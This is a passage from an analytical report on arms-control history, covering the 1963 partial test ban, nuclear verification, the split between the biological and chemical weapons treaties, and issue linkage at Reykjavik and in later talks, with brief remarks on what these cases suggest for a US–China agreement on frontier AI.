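| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, to the end of 1963 | 457 | 136 |
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, from 1964 | 0 | 1,199 |
| France and China, to the end of 1963 | 4 | 5 |
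| France and China, from 1964 | 69 | 177 |

The three signatories fully complied with the treaty's main rule but continued testing underground. The Soviet Union carried out only two underground tests by the end of 1963 and 494 afterwards. Together, the three countries averaged 57 tests a year in 1955–58, before a moratorium, and 58.5 a year in 1964–67. Comparing the later figure with the 177 tests they held in 1962 would exaggerate the treaty's effect, because they were rushing to catch up after the moratorium that year. The treaty probably moved testing underground without slowing it.

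Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for public health, but they also conclude that it helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine. This happened partly because the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, accepted it on conditions that covered further nuclear testing and better equipment for monitoring other countries. The bargain therefore strengthened the main domestic obstacle to a comprehensive ban, but it also funded some of the science needed for one.

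### Thirty-three years to a comprehensive ban

The treaty's preamble committed the three governments to keep negotiating towards an end to all tests. But according to Burr's *The Test Ban Challenge* (2010), President Johnson had little interest in a comprehensive ban beyond its public-relations value, and the Pentagon sharply opposed one because it wanted to test new weapons, including missiles with several independently targeted warheads. When the head of the US arms control agency suggested limiting the size of underground tests, the Atomic Energy Commission objected that this would hamper its programme.

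Richard Nixon signed a limit on the size of nuclear tests with the Soviet Union in 1974, mainly because he wanted a treaty for a summit. Jimmy Carter tried to revive the comprehensive test ban, but the weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs resisted and relations with Moscow collapsed. In January 1979 Carter secretly offered to help China with its underground tests. State Department officials worried that the offer would undermine support for a ban. Moving China's tests underground would have reduced fallout, but it would also have given another country an underground testing programme to protect from a ban.

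According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*, some states tried to make the partial treaty comprehensive in 1988 by proposing an amendment to extend its ban on nuclear tests to all environments, which the United States strongly opposed. The treaty let each of its three original parties veto amendments, so having an existing text to amend didn't help while one of them objected.

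Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994 and ended in 1996, 33 years after the partial ban of 1963. The Soviet Union and the United States had already stopped testing before the talks began, with their last tests in 1990 and 1992. The treaty has never entered into force because 44 named states must all ratify it. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) counted nine whose ratifications were missing, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The tally lists only ten tests from 1997 to October 2025, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea. The great powers nearly stopped testing even though the treaty never became binding, and the change in their relations at the end of the Cold War explains this better than the partial ban does.

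The partial ban may have done more for other agreements. According to the Nuclear Museum, the US State Department holds that the ban had little practical effect on the development of weapons but set an important precedent for arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 refers to the ban's aim of ending all tests. The three powers agreed to monitor the 1963 ban with their own equipment, without inspectors, and the superpowers monitored the SALT agreements of 1972 the same way.

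None of this shows that the later treaties needed the earlier one. Cameron's history traces all three to worries Washington and Moscow shared about other countries. The documents Burr and Montford collected fit that account. Kennedy, for example, wanted a test ban largely to restrain China. Such worries would have pushed the two governments towards a non-proliferation treaty even if they had never banned atmospheric tests. The test ban failed to restrain China, which tested its first bomb 14 months after the signing.

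### Without the partial ban

The evidence from 1963 gives little support to the most serious charge against that year's treaty, that governments would otherwise have banned all tests much sooner. In its own history, included in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), the US arms control agency calls a comprehensive treaty impossible that year because of the dispute over verification. The agency had a reason to say so, since it helped negotiate the smaller treaty, but Burr and Montford reach the same conclusion from the declassified record. Even if Khrushchev had accepted five inspections, Kennedy would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where conservative Republicans had long demanded an ironclad verification system.

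The charge is more plausible for the years that followed. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, so its stated technical objection had largely gone, but political demand for a comprehensive ban was missing. If radioactive fallout had still been turning up in milk, Johnson might have had to take more interest. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had seen part of the problem in 1962. Burr reports that he expected an atmospheric ban to do less than a comprehensive one to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and to do nothing to make testing itself less legitimate.

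But continued fallout might have led to the same partial ban a few years later. The United States had first raised the idea in 1959, and any government under pressure over fallout could have returned to it. Atmospheric testing might also have ended without a treaty, since Kennedy promised in June 1963 not to resume it as long as other countries did not test in the atmosphere.

Historians differ partly because they are judging different results. Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, thinks the partial test ban did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. Burr and Montford put more weight on the failure to get a comprehensive ban. The partial ban probably did little to hurt the chances of a comprehensive one in 1963 but delayed it somewhat after that. The length of any delay is guesswork, because the Pentagon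 and the laboratories would have fought a comprehensive ban in any case.

### How nuclear verification grew

Much of the preparation for the comprehensive ban took place outside any treaty. In March 1976, when no ban on underground tests existed or was close, Sweden submitted two papers on monitoring a test ban to the disarmament conference in Geneva. On 22 July, as Console recounts in *The GSE Story*, the conference set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events.

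The group kept working for twenty years. By August 1991 it had held 32 formal sessions, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), as the Geneva conference was by then called. It developed designs for a worldwide monitoring system and tested them in global exercises. *GSETT 3* (1994) describes plans for the third exercise, an attempt to collect and distribute data as quickly as a working system would. While negotiators were settling the comprehensive treaty in 1996, the scientists could already draw lessons from that exercise, as they did in *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), from the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR. Scientists at NORSAR developed methods that the treaty's data centre now uses every day.

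This is good evidence that technical preparation shortens a negotiation once governments want an agreement, but poor evidence that the preparation requires a partial agreement first. A standing conference gave the experts a mandate, governments paid for their work, and they studied the part of the problem that the 1963 treaty had left out. Their example also shows the limits of expertise, because treaty negotiations didn't open until eighteen years after the group was founded.

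Trained people carried over from earlier talks to later ones. The record of a 1978 meeting of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, at which Sweden praised the experts' first report, lists an A. Akalovsky and an A.S. Fisher among the delegates. They were apparently the Akalovsky who had worked on the talks of the 1950s and 1960s and the Adrian Fisher who had helped run the US arms control agency in the 1960s.

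*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how states have monitored three kinds of nuclear agreement. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons rely on international inspectors, who check each country's declared stocks of nuclear material. US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on arsenals relied on satellites, and some added inspections. Test bans rely mainly on sensors. For each kind of agreement, the strongest monitoring system that states put into wide use has had no known major failure, and it followed a weaker one.

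During the SALT negotiations, the Soviet Union rejected inspections as espionage. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles introduced inspections, and in 1991 the two countries extended them to long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. The International Atomic Energy Agency also expanded its inspections, from research reactors to all of a country's declared nuclear facilities.

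The next improvement in the agency's methods followed a failure. In the early 1990s the world learned that Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons in secret facilities, even though the agency was inspecting its declared ones. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit a much wider range of sites. The weak system helped by giving governments something to improve, but they improved it only because the discovery in Iraq frightened them.

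Baker's pattern also has the selection problem described in the previous section, because it starts from strong systems and finds that a weak one preceded each. Testing whether weak systems lead to strong ones would require following every weak system, including those that never improved. A strong system can also precede a weaker one. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a treaty on their strategic arsenals with no verification of its own, eleven years after a treaty with extensive inspections.

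### Separating biological from chemical weapons

The weak system for controlling biological weapons never became a strong one. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had left states free to make both biological and chemical weapons. In 1968 Britain proposed at the Geneva disarmament talks that states deal with biological weapons first and leave chemical weapons for a later treaty.

The argument for negotiating separately on biological and chemical weapons was that governments could accept an unverified ban on biological weapons. These were slow and unpredictable, and no major army had come to depend on them. Chemical weapons had a long record in battle, and several armies held stocks to deter an enemy from using gas first. Governments would not destroy those stocks without proof that their rivals were doing the same, and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors.

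The Soviet Union and its allies, along with many non-aligned states, wanted a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had treated the two together, and a ban on biological weapons alone might suggest that chemical weapons were more acceptable. Opponents also feared that a separate ban would speed up the chemical arms race, and that governments would lose interest in chemical weapons once they had a success to announce. The same fears apply to partial agreements in general, and delegates voiced them before the biological ban was agreed.

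In November 1969 Nixon unilaterally gave up biological weapons. The Soviet Union changed its position in March 1971 and accepted a separate treaty on them. In April 1972 states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. Those who had wanted a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons got Article IX, in which every party undertakes "to continue negotiations in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement" on chemical weapons. This promise was firmer than the one in 1963 because it is in a binding article rather than the preamble, but it set no deadline and no penalty for delay.

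The convention also had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members had a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme on a huge scale. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, admitted the truth only in 1992.

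The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, 21 years after the Biological Weapons Convention. By then Iraq had used gas extensively against Iran and its own Kurdish population, the Soviet Union had accepted the principle of short-notice inspections, and the Cold War had ended. Bennett's study puts the treaty under the heading "Flawless timing". The convention has its own inspectorate, which confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

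The chemical weapons treaty, which governments agreed on later, has strong verification. Governments began trying to add a verification protocol to the biological weapons treaty in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the treaty still has no inspectors. Leaving out verification made agreement easy in 1972, but the omission has lasted for more than half a century. Bennett generally favours keeping partly successful treaties alive, but says that after repeated violations it can be better to end a treaty than to "let it become a monument to what can be ignored". States kept the biological treaty anyway, and it still legally bans governments from possessing these weapons.

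Defenders of the split say that without it, states would have had no treaty on either biological or chemical weapons until about 1993, leaving the world without a legal ban on possessing biological weapons for two more decades. Critics say that a single treaty would have kept pressure on governments over chemical weapons and eventually brought biological weapons under the same inspectors.

The defenders are probably right about delay. The main obstacles to a chemical treaty were the armies' stockpiles and Soviet resistance to inspection, and negotiating biological and chemical weapons together would have removed neither. The critics' other point is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that a joint treaty would have kept inspections for biological weapons. Vaccine plants and defensive research laboratories can look much like weapons facilities from outside, and companies and governments both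 guard their secrets, so negotiators might have failed to agree on these inspections in 1993, as they did in 2001.

The treaty also had less early effect on the two largest programmes than either side of the argument implies. Nixon had ended the American programme more than two years before the signing, and the Soviet Union continued its own despite the treaty. For those two states in the 1970s, the treaty was close to what Downs and colleagues would call a shallow agreement.

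### What the statistics on spillover measure

Political scientists have looked at large numbers of treaties because two histories are too few to show how often one agreement leads to another. In *Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation* (2013), Brandon Kinne studied bilateral agreements on many subjects, from commodities to fisheries, as a network in which countries are points and agreements are the lines between them. He found that two countries were more likely to sign an agreement if they already had agreements with the same third countries. Countries that had signed many agreements were also more likely to attract new ones, and a state was more likely to sign with countries that resembled its existing partners. His explanation was that other governments learn from a country's agreements whether it can be trusted and what terms it likes.

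That is evidence that cooperation spreads, but it does little to show whether cooperation on one subject spreads to another. Kinne and Peinhardt tested this in *Bilateral treaty networks* (2024), using two kinds of agreement from 1990 to 2010. Bilateral investment treaties protect foreign investors and let them take a host government to international arbitration. Defence cooperation agreements set the terms for joint exercises, research, arms trade and similar work.

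Each network may influence the other while both are growing, so Kinne and Peinhardt used a model that simulates governments adding and dropping agreements one at a time. The model adjusts the weight of each influence until the simulated networks resemble the real ones. They controlled for factors such as distance, trade, UN voting and, for defence agreements, alliances and military power.

An investment treaty between two countries made a defence agreement between them about 95% more likely, but a defence agreement made an investment treaty about 21% less likely. Kinne and Peinhardt had hypothesised that each kind of agreement would encourage the other.

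One explanation for the difference is that governments want different things from investment treaties and defence agreements. A country that exports capital prefers investment partners who will accept its terms, and a partner with many military friends is harder to pressure. Consistent with this, a country with 38 defence agreements, about as many as Argentina had, was about 75% less likely to be chosen for an investment treaty than one with eight, like Ecuador. For defence agreements, governments look for like-minded partners, and two countries with similar sets of investment treaties were more likely to sign one.

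The percentages are relative. If two countries without an investment treaty had a 1% chance of signing a defence agreement in a given year, a 95% increase would raise it to about 2%. The controls are also incomplete. They could miss a quiet improvement in relations that led to an investment treaty one year and a defence agreement two years later, without the treaty causing the agreement.

The results are even harder to apply to arms control. Kinne and Peinhardt chose bilateral agreements partly to avoid the statistical problems of treaties with many members, so their estimates do not cover a negotiation among a hundred states. Defence cooperation agreements are also mostly between partners who want to do something together, and both sides can gain from a joint exercise on the first day. When rivals limit weapons, each gives up something it may want in a war and gains only if the other does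 the same. An adversary can infer very little from a government's successful exercises with friends about whether it would secretly keep a banned missile. Vaynman argues that adversaries in that position sign only with intrusive monitoring, which partners in a defence agreement do not need.

Whether one agreement helps or delays another depends on what each is for, and this is the finding that carries over best. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for arms limits between rivals, and there is little data for one. The longest series of such agreements, the US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties, comes from a single pair of countries.

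## How linking issues changes the chance of agreement

In issue linkage, governments bargain over several issues at once and make agreement on one depend on agreement on another. This can make agreement more likely when states value the issues differently, because they can trade concessions across them. But a dispute over one issue can also block agreement on another that the same states would otherwise have settled. A failed negotiation is therefore hard to interpret as evidence without knowing what other issues were being negotiated.

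### Adding and subtracting issues

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose. A negotiation can succeed only if it has a zone of possible agreement, meaning at least one deal that every party prefers to no deal. Adding or removing an issue can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy this zone.

Suppose X and Y are rival states. An inspection agreement would benefit X by 4 and harm Y by 1, while a cap on missiles would harm X by 2 and benefit Y by 3. Y would reject the inspections alone and X would reject the cap alone, but each gains 2 if they agree to both. Then Y adds a border claim that would benefit Y by 1 and harm X by 5. The larger package would leave X 3 worse off than having no deal, so X refuses it, and both lose the arms agreement they could have had.

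Y may not have wanted the talks to fail. Sebenius found that adding an issue can also bring one-sided gains to a powerful party. If the border claim had reduced X's gain by only 1, X would still have benefited overall and might have accepted it. Y had to guess how much X would accept, and guessed wrong. McKibben's (2014) study of climate negotiations, *To Link or Not to Link?*, likewise describes states adding and subtracting issues to shift the result in their favour.

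*Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018), a survey of economic theory, explains that states rarely negotiate every issue together because each extra issue or party makes bargaining slower and more complicated. Without these difficulties, states could combine all issues in one negotiation and find every possible exchange of concessions. The same difficulties could explain why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones.

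The order of negotiations can matter too. Conconi describes a model by Copeland in which countries that export polluting goods want a free-trade agreement before any talks on pollution, because free trade commits them to pollute more, which strengthens their position in the later talks. Countries that import those goods want to negotiate on both issues together. A government may likewise insist on negotiating issues together because settling one early would give away leverage it wants for the next.

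### When linked promises hold

States must also keep the agreements they make. No world government enforces treaties, so a state has reason to comply only if it would lose more from the other side's retaliation than it would gain by cheating.

Game theorists model this as the same choice repeated in every period. Let T be a state's payoff when it cheats while the other complies, R its payoff when both comply, and P its payoff when neither does. The discount factor, δ, is the weight the government gives to a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. Suppose that each state answers any cheating by never complying again. A state that always complies gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

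δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is what a state gains by cheating once. The denominator is the drop from that successful cheating to the payoff under retaliation.

If two states link two issues so that cheating on either ends cooperation on both, a state that cheats at all may as well cheat on both. Its temptation and punishment are therefore the totals for the two issues. The discount factor needed for the package is the sum of the two issues' numerators divided by the sum of their denominators.

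| | T | R | P | T − R | T − P | Discount factor needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue A alone | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Issue B alone | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| A and B linked | 11 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |

If both governments have a discount factor of 0.6, they would keep an agreement on A but not one on B. Linking the two makes B hold as well, because the prospect of also losing A deters cheating, and each state gets 7 per period instead of 6. At 0.4, they would still keep an agreement on A alone, but not a linked one. If they insist on linking, each gets 3 per period instead of the 6 it would get with an agreement on A alone. Below 0.25 neither agreement holds, and above 0.75 both do, whether or not the states link them.

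The idea of pooling comes from *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990), which is about firms that compete in several markets and want to keep prices high in all of them. If one market has more deterrence than it needs, linkage lets the firms use the surplus in another. Bernheim and Whinston also found that linking identical issues gains nothing, because it increases the temptation and the punishment in the same proportion. For example, two copies of issue A need a discount factor of 2/8, or 0.25, the same as one copy.

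Firms in such a model can always keep their markets separate, so the option of linking them does no harm. The loss at 0.4 comes entirely from the all-or-nothing rule. Two governments that could have signed A alone fail to sign it because at least one of them refuses to separate the issues.

Slow detection makes an agreement harder to sustain because a cheater benefits for longer. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) gives an example of two markets, one with a discount factor of δ and the other with δ², as if firms in the second could respond only every second period. An agreement in the first market alone requires a δ of at least 0.5, and one in the second alone requires at least 0.707, but linking the two markets requires only 0.618. By analogy, an arms agreement that is easy to monitor could help to support one that is hard to monitor.

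Linking issues is riskier when states can mistake bad luck for cheating. Thomas, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, imagined two markets that each have a one-in-four chance of a slump that looks like a rival's price cut. If the firms treat the markets separately, cooperation has a 9/16 chance of surviving in both, a 6/16 chance of surviving in only one and a 1/16 chance of surviving in neither. If a slump in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance that it survives in neither rises to 7/16. Thomas called these strategies too simple, but linking still had drawbacks in a fuller model. When firms could observe one market perfectly and the other only imperfectly, linking them sometimes brought no gain, and frequent false alarms in the second market could destabilise cooperation in the first. Two treaties with ambiguous compliance data would carry the same risk if a false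 alarm about one ended both.

The value of one agreement can also depend on whether another is in force. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* shows that linking issues strengthens deterrence against violations when the issues are substitutes and weakens it when they are complements. Two inspection agreements that reveal much the same facts about an arsenal are substitutes, because a government can tolerate losing one if it keeps the other, but losing both would leave it without that information. A cap on missiles and a limit on missile defences are closer to complements, because the cap is worth less to a state once its rival can build defences against the missiles that remain.

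*Linkage Politics* extends the analysis of these threats to domestic politics, where a broken promise may cause an international agreement to collapse. Kennedy's bargain with the Joint Chiefs of Staff over the 1963 test ban was somewhat similar.

### Alliances and farm trade

Measuring the effect of linkage requires records of failed negotiations, which the arms-control database described earlier lacks. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) assembled such records for one kind of treaty, European alliances, by searching diplomatic histories for failed talks. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) describes the full collection of 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, 127 of which failed.

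Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, matches alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945 in which a state offered trade concessions with similar negotiations in which none did. It reports that adding an economic offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have missed some offers in failed talks, which would exaggerate the effect. Allowing for this, Poast estimated that the effect was at most 23 points. Alliances that included trade terms also seemed more reliable. Countries caught between two hostile rivals were invaded less often if they had such an alliance than if they had another kind or none.

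These results rest on few cases. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer, and only 12 of those offers concerned trade. Before 1860, when European governments placed less value on free trade, trade offers appeared to lower the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points, though Poast warned that this sample was small. The argument made by Downs and colleagues also suggests that states may attach extra issues mainly to treaties they already expect to conclude. As in Fuhrmann and Lupu's study of the NPT, matching may not fully remove this selection effect.

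Poast argued that if linkage works for alliances, where a state's survival may be at stake, it should work in negotiations on many other subjects. The inference is weaker for arms control between rivals. States negotiating an alliance often fear the same enemy, and a trade concession can compensate the one that gains less, but rivals fear each other, and trade that makes a rival richer may also help it buy weapons.

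States that accepted arms limits in return for economic benefits have mostly been weaker than the states offering them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for security assurances, reactor fuel and other compensation. In the same year North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors, but the deal had collapsed by 2003. A US–China agreement on frontier AI would differ from both because it would have to be a mutual limit between military equals.

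Linkage can also change who lobbies a government. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999 over farm trade, one of the hardest sectors to open. Japan and the EU opened their farm markets further when the negotiating institution tied agriculture to industrial goods. The link gave industry more at stake in the talks, so farmers faced more organised opposition at home. An institution makes such a link more believable because negotiators cannot easily drop the part they dislike. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, for example, governments decided at the outset that members would have to accept most of the agreements as a package. Poast objected that Davis inferred linkage from the setting of the talks and did not record actual offers.

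Arms control seldom has a group like the industrial exporters, since few companies profit when a rival country dismantles its missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it. American chemical companies would have lost sales if the United States had not joined, so they lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997. This resembles the mechanism Davis described, but it depended on a commercial market for the chemicals the treaty controlled. Autonomous weapons might offer less of this leverage than frontier AI, where companies want access to chips and foreign customers.

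Threatening outsiders' trade is risky if they can retaliate. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) models countries that refuse to trade freely with anyone who does not help supply a shared benefit, such as a stable climate. When outsiders can impose tariffs of their own, the best case is a coordination game, in which each country wants to join only if enough others do. If too few join, trade suffers and countries still do not get the shared benefit.

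Barrett and Dannenberg then tested two ways of deciding on linkage in the laboratory. Groups tried linkage more often when any one player could impose it, but they coordinated less successfully and did worse overall than when linkage required enough votes to make joining worthwhile for everyone else. The players were not nuclear rivals, and the model's countries were identical, so the experiment is better evidence about how to design an inducement to join than about whether the United States or China would accept a limit on its forces.

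### Reykjavik and the separate missile treaty

The best-documented case of negotiators separating linked arms-control issues began in Reykjavik in October 1986. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed deep cuts in long-range nuclear weapons, as well as the intermediate-range missiles that threatened Europe. They had agreed in 1985 to seek a separate interim agreement on the intermediate-range missiles, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. At Reykjavik they agreed on its main terms, which would have removed these missiles from Europe and left each side 100 warheads on them elsewhere.

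But Gorbachev wanted a single package that also restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, partly in space. Both leaders were willing to keep the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences for about ten more years. According to the record published by the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, they argued over what research and testing to allow during that time. Gorbachev wanted to confine this work to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. They left without any agreement, including on the missiles in Europe.

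Some Soviet officials hinted in the following days that separate agreements might still be possible, but a spokesman in Moscow ruled them out, saying "we cannot divide this package", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Bars Separate Euromissile Pact*. Yet Politburo notes in the National Security Archive show that by 30 October Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording on SDI research. By then the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and force out some of the advisers behind the proposals, and the American military was resisting the idea of abolishing ballistic missiles.

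In February 1987 prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow. According to the National Security Archive (2019), American representatives told Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet military chief, that linking the issues in a package was blocking progress and that the two governments should negotiate them separately. At a Politburo meeting on 26 February, Andrei Gromyko suggested that they "tear the SS-20s from the package", referring to the main Soviet intermediate-range missile. The notes in the Archive show that he called this a step backwards but thought it could produce a partial agreement.

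Two days later the Soviet Union proposed a separate treaty. In a paper reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, it wrote that "we effectively have a fully prepared accord". Reagan welcomed the change on 3 March, saying it removed "a serious obstacle" (Reagan Library, 1987). Moscow had dropped its demands about SDI and long-range missiles, and its demand to freeze British and French nuclear forces, according to a newspaper report from that month in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive.

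The accord was still incomplete. American officials counted about a dozen unresolved issues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obstacles to Missile Pact Remain*. On 27 March Reagan still insisted on equal limits for shorter-range missiles, according to another statement in the Reagan Library. Gorbachev later agreed to eliminate those too, and in July offered to give up the 100 warheads that each side was to keep outside Europe. In December 1987 the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

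The failure at Reykjavik would have misled a forecaster about intermediate-range missiles, because the obstacle was SDI and the superpowers reached agreement on the missiles within fourteen months. Separating the missiles from the rest of the package was not enough to produce the treaty, since Gorbachev also had to make further concessions. The package may also have helped, because it gave both leaders a reason to settle terms at Reykjavik that they could use later. Relations were also changing in the ways Vaynman describes, so a separate treaty might have been harder to conclude a few years earlier.

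The two classes of missile also differed in how closely they were tied to missile defence. The Soviet Union's intermediate-range SS-20s could reach Europe and Asia but not the American mainland, so a shield over the United States had little bearing on them. Such a shield might work better against long-range missiles if the Soviet Union kept fewer of them. Gorbachev therefore gave up less by separating intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over defences. Negotiators had the basic formula for START, the treaty on long-range weapons, by December 1987, according to War on the Rocks, a defence website. But Moscow did not drop its demand for a linked agreement on missile defences until September 1989, and the two governments signed START in July 1991.

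The Soviet Union lost some leverage by separating the issues, as Gromyko had recognised, and it never got the new limits on SDI that it had sought at Reykjavik. This mattered less than Soviet leaders had feared, because the United States never built the system Reagan had described.

### The Conference on Disarmament

Dropping a linked demand does not always bring agreement. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 members and works by consensus, has not negotiated a treaty since the comprehensive test ban of 1996.

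The next treaty was meant to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Members had agreed on a mandate in 1995, and a committee met briefly in 1998. China then wanted parallel negotiations on preventing an arms race in outer space, largely because of American plans for missile defence. The United States would not negotiate on space. Many non-aligned states also wanted the conference to take up nuclear disarmament. Members could not adopt a programme of work without settling these disputes, so they went years without negotiating the production ban.

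Negotiations on a fissile material treaty faced obstacles besides the link to space. In 2003 China accepted a mandate only to discuss outer space, but negotiations did not follow. In 2004 the United States announced that it no longer believed anyone could effectively verify the treaty. In 2009, under a new American administration that again favoured verification, the conference finally adopted a programme of work, but Pakistan blocked its implementation. Pakistan objected mainly to the treaty itself. A ban on future production would leave existing stocks alone, and Pakistan believed that India's stocks would give India a permanent advantage.

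Linking the proposed ban on producing nuclear material to the dispute over space made it hard to tell who opposed the ban. While China and the United States argued about space, a government with its own objections to the ban did not need to use its veto or explain them. An observer in 2002 might reasonably have blamed the whole deadlock on space and expected a settlement there to end it. A nearly finished text is better evidence that a linked dispute is the real obstacle than anyone's public explanation. Negotiators had such a text on intermediate-range missiles when the Soviet Union separated that issue from the others in 1987, but governments had not even agreed on whether the production ban should deal with existing stocks.

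### Ukraine, Taiwan and the nuclear talks

The New START treaty of 2010 differs because Russia and the United States were already carrying it out. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, under its own counting rules, and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in February 2021 extended the treaty by the five years its terms allowed. Russia invaded Ukraine a year later, and in August 2022 it refused to let inspections resume, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States.

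On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He argued that the United States could not seek Russia's defeat in Ukraine and also expect to inspect its nuclear bases, some of which Ukrainian drones had attacked. He also raised British and French nuclear forces, an issue Gorbachev had set aside in 1987. The United States offered to discuss arms control separately from the war, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected this in January 2024, so Russia was linking the two issues deliberately.

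Russia nevertheless said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits until the treaty expired, although American inspectors could no longer check. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the expiry if the United States did the same. This suggests that Russia still found them acceptable, or at least did not want to pay for a build-up while fighting a war. Its reasons for stopping inspections are less clear. It may have stopped them only because of Ukraine, or the war may have given it a chance to end visits that its military already disliked.

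When New START expired in February 2026, the war in Ukraine was one of several reasons it had no successor. Donald Trump wanted an agreement that included China, which had a much smaller arsenal and refused to join. Russia objected to American plans for a much larger missile defence. A forecaster who blamed only the war would therefore overestimate how much a ceasefire would improve the chance of a new treaty.

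China used linkage much earlier in negotiations. Chinese and American officials met in Washington in November 2023 for their first arms-control talks in nearly five years. In July 2024, China's foreign ministry said it had put off discussing another round because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. The two governments had no draft treaty or limit under discussion, and American officials had already complained that China would not engage with their proposals for reducing nuclear risks.

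China therefore lost little by suspending the talks. The suspension was a convenient way to protest, whether China was willing to accept limits eventually or opposed them entirely. China was also selective about what it refused. Four months later, although the dispute over Taiwan had not changed, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which required little of either government.

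### Reading a failure caused by an outside dispute

Failed talks are weaker evidence about whether governments could agree on the issue under negotiation when they also have a dispute over something else. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that two governments could accept a limit on some weapon if they negotiated on nothing else. Suppose also that, without outside disputes, talks would fail 20% of the time if the limit was acceptable and 90% if it was not. A failure without outside disputes would then lower the forecast to about 18%.

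A quarrel over territory might also have an 80% chance of ending the talks, whatever the governments think of the limit. The talks would then fail 84% of the time if the limit was acceptable and 98% if it was not. A failure would lower the forecast only to about 46%. If the forecaster were certain that the quarrel had ended the talks, and would have done so whether or not the limit was acceptable, the failure would not change the forecast.

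In August 1968, Lyndon Johnson was about to announce a summit with the Soviet Union to open strategic arms talks, but he called it off when Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks opened in November 1969 and produced the SALT agreements in 1972, so the cancellation had shown very little about whether the two governments could agree on missiles.

Outside disputes do not stop every negotiation, though, and governments choose which talks to give up. On 8 May 1972 Richard Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports, which Soviet supply ships were using. Leonid Brezhnev could have cancelled their summit in protest, but he received Nixon in Moscow two weeks later and they signed the SALT agreements. A government that breaks off talks over something else either values them less than the protest or expects to resume them easily. The decision is some evidence about the issue, but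 only about how the government ranks the agreement against other aims. It does not show whether the government would accept the limit in calmer times.

The same failure is much stronger evidence about other agreements that the outside dispute could also block. The war in Ukraine would have made almost any new treaty between Washington and Moscow harder. A treaty on frontier AI would similarly depend on the United States and China, which still disagree over Taiwan and whose summits in 2026 also dealt with trade and chip controls. The treaty would have to survive such disputes for as long as it was in force. After Russia suspended New START, satellites could still count missile silos and submarines, so the loss of inspections mattered less. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot see what its chips are computing, so an AI agreement might not last long if an unrelated dispute ended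 inspections.

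## Which weapons limits succeed, and whether the same conditions hold for advanced AI

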